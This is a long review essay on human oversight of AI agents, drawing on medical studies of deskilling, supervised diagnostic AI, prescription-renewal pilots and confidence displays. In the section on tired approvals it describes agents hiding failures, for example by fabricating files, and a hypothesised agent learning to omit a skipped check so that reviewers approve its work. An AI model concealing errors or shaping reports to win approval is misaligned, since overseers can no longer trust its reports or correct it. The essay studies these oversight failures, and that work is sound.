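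The trial makes a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in odds runs from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%, although the two studies counted different kinds of polyp. The software didn't help these doctors find more polyps. They may have largely ignored it, in which case their own skill would have been unlikely to fade. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could hide a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

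Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using the software for their other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so the loss may be temporary. People who oversee agents are like the Polish doctors, since they keep using the agents and only occasionally have to rely on their own judgement. If the loss disappears after a break from AI, regular periods of unaided work might be enough to prevent it.

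Using AI during training may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of doctors who had trained with and without detection software. Those who had trained with it did better, but the study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could account for the result.

Radiotherapy planning is more like agent oversight than colonoscopy is, because in a colonoscopy the doctor still does the whole examination herself. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had introduced software to draft radiation plans. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one planner, who used to work out three or four candidate plans by hand, now often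 stopped at one or two once she had seen the software's plan. By the ninth month, at least three planners admitted that they had become slower and less skilled at manual planning. When the researchers asked a couple of staff to make a plan without the software, it took them longer than it once had.

Most of this evidence is self-reported, the exercise was informal, and there was no comparison group. The quality of the plans stayed acceptable, so the study is better evidence of a change in working habits than of harm to patients. Passi co-wrote this study, the study of developers and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the evidence and the argument come partly from the same person. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that followed reviewers of agents for months and then tested their skill without the agent, so for agents this central step still rests on analogy.

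### Tired approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues propose that poor oversight could also make the agents worse. Developers commonly train language models on human judgements, and often evaluate a deployed agent by how many tasks it completes and how often users reject its work. A tired reviewer may approve anything with a fluent explanation. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next reviewer then has less information and approves even faster. For example, if the refund administrator approves more requests when the agent doesn't mention that it skipped the eligibility check, an agent trained on her approvals would learn not to mention it.

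This loop is a hypothesis, and there is evidence for only parts of it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and other work in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. None of this research traces a decline in reviewers' attention through the training data to a worse agent. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that developers are moving from human feedback to feedback from other AI models. That shift would weaken the loop but also remove a source of human correction.

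A similar problem could arise without any training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task, and recommends relaxing the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. If the evidence of reliability is approvals from people who had stopped reading what they approved, an agent could gain freedom because nobody noticed its errors.

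### Six kinds of remedy

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies in six categories. They take most of them from earlier work, much of it on other kinds of automation, and mark two as their own proposals.

| Category | Examples | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own decision first, choose whether to see the AI's answer at all, or say what evidence would change their mind | Earlier research, including experiments on AI advice |
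| Decision design | The agent may take only certain actions without approval; reviewers see related actions as one batch; software checks whatever needs no judgement | Earlier research and current practice with agents |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks review times and disagreement rates, plants known errors and audits past approvals | Earlier research, including work on alert fatigue and airport security |
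| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's style changes as they tire | New proposals |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI, learn to tell fluent answers from correct ones, and learn to notice when their attention slips | Earlier research |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts | Earlier research on attention, and aviation's rules on rest |
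| Role design | Reviewers know the subject, gain nothing from approval and have no volume targets | Earlier research on human oversight |

Planting errors is the most direct way to check whether a reviewer is paying attention. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether the screeners notice. A company could likewise add a fake refund request, dated well past the deadline, to the administrator's queue. If she approved it, the company could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

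The two new proposals rely on subtler signs. If an administrator stops opening the service log for large refunds, she may have stopped reviewing, even if her decisions still look reasonable. The company could also check whether the agent's summaries become shorter or more confident at the times of day when reviewers are tired, which might mean that the agent is adapting to them. Mitchell and colleagues do not report testing either idea.

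Mitchell and colleagues' strongest argument against relying on displays is that a warning helps only someone who reads it, whereas breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits still work after a reviewer's judgement has begun to slip. They acknowledge that these measures also have drawbacks, since monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and people may adjust their behaviour to suit whatever the employer measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company times her can leave a request open while she does something else.

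Some of the remedies also conflict. A dedicated reviewer has no stake in the agent's task, but if she only reviews, she stops practising the work she is supposed to judge. A company that separates the roles would therefore need to rotate reviewers or have them regularly do the work unaided. Some of the radiotherapy staff had already found ways to practise. One made at least one plan a week without the software, and another started a weekly contest to predict its output. Administrators could similarly predict refund amounts with almost no extra effort, but it is unknown whether this would preserve their skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to skill loss.

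### Will people adapt, or better tools suffice?

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adjust to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Some clinical evidence supports this. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists described learning where their software tended to go wrong and rechecking those findings more carefully. The surgeon Nabil Chehade gives another example in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). He once worried that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic methods wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong, but he says that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to.

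Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The second point is a fair answer to the radiologists' experience, because knowledge of a tool's weak spots loses value when an update changes them. They also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is early evidence about writing and has little bearing on oversight. Chehade's example differs because the surgeons didn't keep the old skill, and better technology made it unnecessary. Nobody can yet say that technology has made the skill of catching an agent's mistakes unnecessary.

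The objection that better tools will solve the problem comes closest to the view of Sheng and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with it, and several of their remedies are interface features. One is to have reviewers record their decision before seeing the agent's, which is nearly the same as the clinical pattern Delayed Prediction. But they argue that people need judgement to use an explanation, that explanations can be wrong or sway the reader, and that no interface fully makes up for long sessions or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

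Passi and Singh want interfaces to show the few signs that let a user recognise a failure in time to act, instead of everything the agent does. In the fly laboratory they describe, a researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the lines did not rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could check this at a glance, but only because he knew how flies walk. Even then, the lines would still look right if the agent shifted every label by one video frame. In an earlier position paper, *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, Passi went further and argued that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible.

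Mitchell and colleagues answer the remaining objection, that alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) will remove the need for oversight. They argue that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, that regulations require oversight now, and that even a very good agent will sometimes get a request wrong because users want different and sometimes conflicting things. Training on users' preferences is not a safe substitute for oversight if those users have stopped checking. Developers can still give more of the checking to software, as the Singapore Consensus recommends and Mitchell and colleagues do with their automated checks. People would then see fewer cases, most of them difficult, and would have had less practice at handling them, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

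## The case for copying how physicians supervise other clinicians

Physicians often take responsibility for patients whom a colleague has examined. A nurse practitioner, a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and treat, may see the patient and propose a plan. The physician later reads the notes and countersigns a prescription or referral. Vedadi and colleagues built a version of this arrangement for an AI that interviews patients. A similar arrangement for AI agents would let a reviewer judge a finished case when it suits her, instead of following the fast stream of steps that worries Mitchell and colleagues.

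But medicine has no single supervision procedure to copy. Depending on the US state, a nurse practitioner may work independently, under a written agreement with a physician, or under continual direction, and physicians differ in how they check the work. Vedadi and colleagues therefore designed their own procedure around AI, and they do not present it as a replica of current supervision.

### How g-AMIE prepares a case

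The system, g-AMIE, is a restricted version of Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). It interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice, which means a diagnosis or a patient-specific recommendation, such as a test or a drug.

The interview has three phases. The AI first collects the patient's symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises what it has heard and invites corrections. In one simulated case, a woman with burning stomach pain waited until this last phase to mention that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding. She also asked whether she might have cancer. The AI replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review her case.

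A second agent checks each reply before the patient sees it, because a model trained to be helpful may give in to a worried patient who presses for an answer. If the checker finds medical advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. To test the checker, Vedadi and colleagues had three medical students label 1,309 turns from older conversations. The students agreed with one another 80% of the time. In 96% of turns, the checker matched the labels of the two students who agreed with each other most often.

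When the interview ends, a third agent writes the case note and the draft message for the physician, who can edit and approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. The agent records the facts first, works out the diagnosis and plan from them, and writes the message last.

### The clinician cockpit

Vedadi and colleagues call the physician's screen the "clinician cockpit". They designed it with ten outpatient physicians, whose experience ranged from six to more than thirty years. In hour-long sessions, the physicians described how they take over a patient from a colleague. They then had 20 minutes to sketch a screen for supervising the AI. The researchers asked them to think of the AI as a junior doctor checking in by text.

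All ten wanted the case in the form of a SOAP note, a format that the physician Lawrence Weed devised in the 1960s. The letters stand for its four sections:

- *Subjective*: what the patient reports
- *Objective*: measurements, examination findings and test results
- *Assessment*: the likely diagnosis, the alternatives and the reasons
- *Plan*: further tests, treatment, referrals and follow-up.

Physicians learn this format in training, so they know where to find the reason for the visit and the severity of the symptoms. The ten also wanted to be able to read the original conversation and edit any section of the note.

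The finished screen shows the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the message on the right, with the two possible decisions below it. The note's fixed format also makes a missing allergy history visible, because the AI has to fill in every heading of the factual sections and writes "N/A" where the conversation yielded nothing.

### Sixty simulated patients

The test of this arrangement used 60 scenarios in which actors played patients. Each scenario went to g-AMIE and to two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians. The other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who also diagnose and treat patients, usually in collaboration with a physician. Twenty physicians with more experience supervised all the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. Other physicians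 then rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Asked about listed warning symptoms | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Top diagnosis matched the scenario | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Supervisor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

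An AI model scored the diagnoses against the condition written into each scenario. Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, although that comparison was not part of the randomized trial. Supervising the human clinicians was slightly quicker still, probably because their notes were shorter.

The clinicians' results are weak evidence of how they would perform at work. They had not been trained to interview patients only by text or to withhold advice, and physicians in particular learn to link their questions to a diagnosis they then discuss with the patient. The trial is better evidence that an AI can prepare a case an experienced physician finds usable.

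### What the supervisors' edits achieved

The evidence that supervision improved the cases is much weaker. Supervisors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. Their edits helped more often when they reviewed the human clinicians' work, improving 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and ten of the other group's.

The raters also considered only half of the supervisors' decisions on g-AMIE's cases appropriate, compared with 40.0% and 28.3% for the two human groups. In 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, they thought the supervisor had not edited the message appropriately, and in another 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. Yet the supervisors had accepted 93.3% of the messages. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that supervisors reviewed the messages well.

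Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The AI's diagnoses were good to begin with, so they had more room to get worse. The supervisors had no training for the task. They also edited with different readers in mind, such as the patient, the next clinician or the billing office, and the raters may have had another reader in mind. Some of the edits helped. Supervisors consistently corrected details the AI had invented or got wrong, and they improved its follow-up recommendations, but they made its choice of tests worse.

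Another possibility is that g-AMIE was better at diagnosis than the people correcting it. The trial can't show whether it was, because the supervisors did not diagnose the same patients on their own. Sixty cases are also too few to show how often a supervisor would stop a rare but dangerous mistake, and stopping such mistakes may be the main reason to have a supervisor.

The seven supervisors interviewed afterwards also found editing mentally demanding. They wanted more than two options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a laboratory test or calling an ambulance. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied a possible way to reduce the effort of editing. Nine eye doctors answered patients' questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing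 but introduced errors. A programmer who tells a coding agent to revise its work makes the same trade-off, and also has to check the new version.

A good draft does not always save time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 cases and rated them about as good as their own. Reviewing the reports saved no time, because the physicians were still responsible for the result and checked all of it. With g-AMIE, supervisors saved time because they did not have to repeat the interview. An agent's reviewer can expect a similar saving only if checking the work takes much less time than doing it.

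### Real patients in Boston

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic who had urgent care appointments within the next five days. The AI discussed possible diagnoses directly with the patients while a physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if she saw a risk of harm. The study therefore did not test asynchronous oversight.

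The physicians never had to stop a conversation. On three occasions they added something themselves, once because the AI had described a past operation as upcoming. The AI's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Raters who did not know who had written each plan found the AI's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinicians who later saw the patients, but less practical and cost-effective. The results are encouraging, but live supervision occupies a physician for the whole conversation, which Vedadi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

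The study also shows how a later review can fail for mundane reasons. The clinic sent each transcript and summary to the clinician who would see the patient. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 of them reported that they hadn't had a chance to read either document. The AI was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to email the transcripts. Some clinicians also disliked receiving them outside their preparation time, because they then had to review the same patient twice. Patients whose documents went unread still saw a clinician, whereas an unread case in g-AMIE's queue would leave the patient without an answer.

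### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's pilot, which began in Utah in January 2026, is closer to asynchronous oversight. The company's AI questions patients who want to renew a prescription for one of about 190 common drugs, then either recommends renewal or refers the case to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. This phase lasts for 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

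Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When they didn't, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals on clinical grounds overly cautious.

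The 97% figure offers limited reassurance because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. That review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the first physician approved a renewal too readily, nobody checked it again. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

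Later phases relax the supervision. Healthesystems describes a second phase in which physicians review every decision after the fact for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare describes a check of 10% of cases. Retrospective review can find a pattern of errors, but it is auditing rather than asynchronous oversight because the patient may already have taken the drug.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Utah went further in October and approved three more pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management,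 women’s health*, 2026).

Supervising an AI system less as it builds a record of good work resembles how junior doctors earn independence. But unlike a junior doctor, an AI system can have its underlying model replaced. Halfway through the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues switched to a faster model because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but one model's good record is weaker evidence of how its replacement will perform.

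### Holding an agent's work until someone approves it

Vedadi and colleagues do not apply their arrangement to agents outside medicine. To work there, it would need a pause before anything takes effect, a standard case summary, access to the source record, and a reviewer who could do the task herself. Suppose a shop's billing program has been charging some customers sales tax twice, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent has to edit the program's files, run commands to test the repair, and run another to refund the overcharged customers.

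The file edits are easy to hold back because the agent can work on a copy of the program while the shop keeps using the old version until someone approves the new one. Programmers already review one another's changes this way, so this review is probably the closest existing equivalent to a physician's countersignature.

Commands are harder to hold for approval because the agent needs their results to continue. g-AMIE can finish its interview without doing anything to the patient, so one pause at the end is enough. The coding agent can't tell whether its repair works until it has run the tests. It could run the tests freely on the copy with made-up customers and hold only the refund command for approval. But if a later step depends on the result of the refunds, the agent has to wait for the reviewer and then probably ask her again. A long task could need a dozen such pauses, which would turn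 the arrangement back into a series of approval requests.

Someone also has to decide which commands to hold. A second agent could screen each one, as g-AMIE's checker screens replies. If it were right 96% of the time, it would misjudge about eight commands in a task with 200. Some would be false alarms, but others could be harmful commands that it lets through, and the damage could be lasting. A physician, by contrast, can still correct a premature remark about a diagnosis when she writes to the patient. It would be safer to withhold the agent's permission to run commands that could delete data or move money until a person approves them.

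### A standard summary

The SOAP format would need new contents, but its separation of facts, conclusions and proposals fits the billing repair well.

| Section | What the note on the billing repair would contain |
|---|---|
| Subjective | What the owner asked for and how she described the problem |
| Objective | The faulty code, the results of tests and the output of commands |
| Assessment | The likely cause of the double charge, and other possible causes |
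| Plan | The proposed edits, the commands awaiting approval and how to undo them |

Separate headings for observations and conclusions would let a reviewer see whether the agent had observed something or only concluded it. If the agent had to fill in every heading, an entry such as "tests on tax-exempt customers: N/A" would also show the reviewer that it hadn't run those tests.

An agent designer can't copy the reviewers' familiarity with the format. The ten physicians chose SOAP notes because they had used them throughout their careers, but people who review agents have no common training. Programmers are used to seeing a written description of a change alongside the changed lines, so a designer might do better to add the missing headings to that description. The designer should also limit its length, because g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians' and many of the supervisors'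 edits only shortened them.

### The record behind the summary

The transcript in the cockpit lets a physician look for omissions in the note, but this is slow. In a preliminary study in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources and marked important sentences the summary had left out. They spent about 11 minutes on each summary. When software also flagged likely omissions, the clinicians and the flags together covered more of the true omissions, and the reviews took no longer. The flags alone covered only 57%, so they could not have replaced the clinicians' reading.

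The same idea would suit the billing repair. Software could compare the agent's log with its note and flag a failed test or a deleted file that the note omits. The flags would give the reviewer a place to start in a log that may be far longer than a patient interview.

A transcript records everything the patient typed, but it may leave out important facts about the patient's health. The physicians in Utah judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention another drug, the physician could miss it too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The coding agent's reviewer can check more than the physician could, because she can open the changed files and rerun the tests herself instead of relying on the agent's account. The refund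 command is an exception, because its log may show only that it ran, and she would have to check the shop's accounts to see who received money.

### A reviewer who could do the task

Vedadi and colleagues chose supervisors with at least five years of experience who had already supervised others. Someone using an AI agent may lack comparable expertise. If the shop's owner can't program, she can approve the new billing code but can't judge it, so her approval adds little protection. She would need a programmer to sign off on it.

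People also seem to rely on AI more where they know less. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases and could revise them after seeing an AI's advice. The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and doubled from 30.2% to 60.4% in specialist cases. The physicians left 22.1% of their plans unchanged in ordinary clinic cases, but only 7.5% in specialist ones. The revisions helped because the advice was usually better than the physicians' own plans. If the advice had been wrong, they would have been least able to notice in the specialist cases, where they changed their plans most often.

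Expertise did not guarantee good supervision in the g-AMIE trial either, and an agent may eventually program better than anyone available to check it. But a reviewer can still have knowledge that the agent lacks. The Boston clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than the AI's, and the eye doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study often edited drafts to fit local practice and what their patients expected. The shop's owner knows which customers are exempt from sales tax and which have already had a refund in cash, so she could usefully approve the list of refunds and leave the code to a programmer.

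## Whether showing the AI's confidence helps reviewers catch errors

A programmer who signs off on the shop's billing repair can't recheck everything the agent did, so it would help her to know which parts are most likely to be wrong. Many clinical screens show the model's confidence beside its prediction for this purpose, a pattern Sheng and colleagues call Confidence-Enhanced Prediction. A confidence figure can improve her decisions only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong and she can do better than the AI on the parts where its confidence is low.

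### Five ways to show uncertainty

The simplest way to show a model's confidence is as a percentage, such as "melanoma, 70%" for a photograph of a mole. When the model predicts a quantity, such as months of survival, the screen can show an interval around the predicted value. A 90% interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

A band replaces the number with a word or a colour, such as "high" or amber. It is quick to read, but if "high" starts at 70%, a diagnosis at 71% looks the same as one at 99%. Colours may also already have a meaning in the hospital's record system. A physician interviewed for *Be Really Careful about That* (Butler, Doubleday and colleagues, 2025) warned against using a different scheme, because clinicians won't switch between the two in a stressful moment.

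The screen can also list every answer that remains plausible, such as "melanoma or benign mole". Conformal prediction produces such lists with a guarantee about how often they contain the right answer. A developer who wants the list to include the right diagnosis 90% of the time might take 99 diagnosed moles that were not used to train the model, and record the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis of each. She then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. If it is 15%, the list for a new mole includes every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

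If C(X) is the list for case X and Y is the true diagnosis, the guarantee is that P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.9. It holds even if the model's percentages are wrong, although a poor model produces longer lists. But it assumes that new patients resemble the 99 patients, and it is an average over all patients, so the lists could contain the true diagnosis for 95% of harmless moles and only 60% of melanomas.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with 450 paid participants on three general tasks. People who saw conformal lists gave more correct answers than people who saw lists of a fixed length. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, so the advantage came either from the conformal lists being shorter on average or from their length showing how uncertain the model was.

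These participants were not clinicians, and medical lists may be less precise. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026), the lists for images of cervical cells reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is also unclear how people should best use such lists. A doctor can weigh a 70% chance of melanoma against the harm of an unnecessary biopsy, but a list of two diagnoses doesn't show which is more likely.

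A system that can abstain gives no answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Some physicians want this option. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

### Calibration and discrimination

As a formula, calibration means that P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every level of confidence p.

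Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. Researchers group the model's answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

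Now suppose two models each diagnose the same 20 moles and get 14 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% for ten moles, 60% for the other ten | 70% for all twenty |
| Correct diagnoses | 8 of the first ten, 6 of the others | 14 of twenty |
| Expected calibration error | ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help a doctor decide which moles to examine again. A doctor using Model A could recheck the ten moles with 60% confidence and find four of the six errors. A model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence is called discrimination. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better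 than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

If Model A abstained whenever its confidence was below 80%, its accuracy would rise from 70% to 80%, but the doctor would get no help with half the moles.

### Experiments with clinicians

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 people, most of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees, to diagnose images of skin lesions, first alone and then with help from a model. When the screen showed a probability for each of seven possible diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing only the probability of malignancy did not improve accuracy, probably because the task was to name the exact diagnosis. People were also more likely to change their diagnosis when the model gave another one a much higher probability.

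Tschandl and colleagues compared showing the AI's percentages with using no AI, so the gain in accuracy includes the benefit of seeing the model's preferred diagnosis, which could be shown without percentages. When they altered the percentages to favour a random wrong diagnosis, a median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and experts also did worse.

Developers sometimes hope that showing the AI's certainty will help reviewers catch its errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians' accuracy was 62.5% when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. The developers plan to show the model's certainty in future versions, but that would help only if the model is less certain about the diagnoses it gets wrong.

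*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of a confidence display. In this trial, 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. All of them received AI advice for 100 bottles. Half also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities that the model had generated for its identification of the pill. A narrow cluster near 100% indicated high confidence. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

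| Contents and AI advice | Bottles | Advice alone | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI accepts | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI accepts | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 100 | 94.2% | 93.1% |

At these rates, pharmacists with the histogram missed about 1.2 of the 24 wrong drugs on average, compared with 2.3 for those without it. They also rejected nearly six of the 76 correctly filled bottles, compared with 3.5. So they caught more of the wrong drugs but made slightly more mistakes overall. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more cautious.

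A pharmacy might accept this trade-off, since a needless second look does less harm than a wrong drug. But Lester and colleagues had lowered the model's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% to give participants enough errors to find. In ordinary use, most bottles would be correctly filled and accepted by the AI, and the histogram did worst on those bottles. The paper also describes the histogram as a safeguard against wrong approvals, but that result comes from only two bottles. With 15 pharmacists in each group, 25 of 30 decisions were correct with the histogram, compared with 23 of 30 in the comparison group.

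*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) studied 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast ultrasound images. When the AI's confidence score, meaning the model's highest probability, was below 90%, the clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score. Higher scores went with slightly lower accuracy, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to overreliance. But high scores did not significantly raise trust or agreement, so their analysis gives this explanation little support. The high and low scores also appeared with different images, and every clinician went through the conditions in the same order.

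The reviewer's own certainty also seems to matter. In the skin cancer experiment, experts benefited from the AI only when they were unsure of their first diagnosis. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference summary, describes a similar pattern in a randomized study of radiologists, where errors fell by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. A screen could therefore show the AI's answer only when the reviewer is unsure and the AI is confident.

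*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI. A shop owner who can't program would have the same problem if an AI agent expressed doubt about a line of code.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians' preferences are useful for making a display readable. Butler and colleagues interviewed 15 clinicians, including a physician who preferred rough bands to exact numbers for each factor's contribution to a risk score and a nurse who thought percentages would be easier to explain to patients. In *Design of an interface to communicate artificial intelligence-based prognosis*, Staes, Beck and colleagues (2023) showed a survival forecast to 13 oncologists, who wanted it in months instead of days. Early in that project,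 some members of the design team mistook the model's output, which was only a value for classifying risk, for the patient's expected survival, and users could make the same mistake.

But reviewers' preference for a display is weak evidence that it improves their accuracy. Pharmacists had asked to see the model's probabilities when Lester and colleagues were designing the screen, and *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025), a companion study, found that the histogram increased their trust. However, their overall accuracy was slightly lower with the histogram.

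Other studies measure trust or acceptance and treat a rise as success. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. Showing uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut review time from 45 seconds to 39. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode only 1.7% of predictions made with 90 to 99% confidence. Neither result shows that reviewers caught more errors, and a low override rate is desirable only if those predictions were right.

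### Fifty steps at 99%

A display could show a confidence figure for each step an agent takes. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The run would have about a 40% chance of containing an error, even though the reviewer would see 99% beside every step.

The steps of a real run are not independent, because an agent that misreads the task at the start will get many later steps wrong for the same reason. Suppose 99% of steps are right on average in 50-step runs, which means one wrong step for every two runs. The share of flawless runs can then be anywhere from 50%, if no run has more than one wrong step, to 99%, if every step is wrong in the runs that contain errors. This range is possible even though the confidence figure on each step is perfectly calibrated.

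Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibrated confidence at each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence over a whole run. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and confirmed that errors at different steps were linked. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

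Agents can also recover from errors, so a wrong step does not always lead to a wrong result. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. One agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence was 70% and then 65% during its first searches, which were about ambassadors, but it later abandoned those searches and found the right man only after changing direction twice. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change.

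### Agents' confidence in the whole task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then examined the finished code for each task and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
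| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

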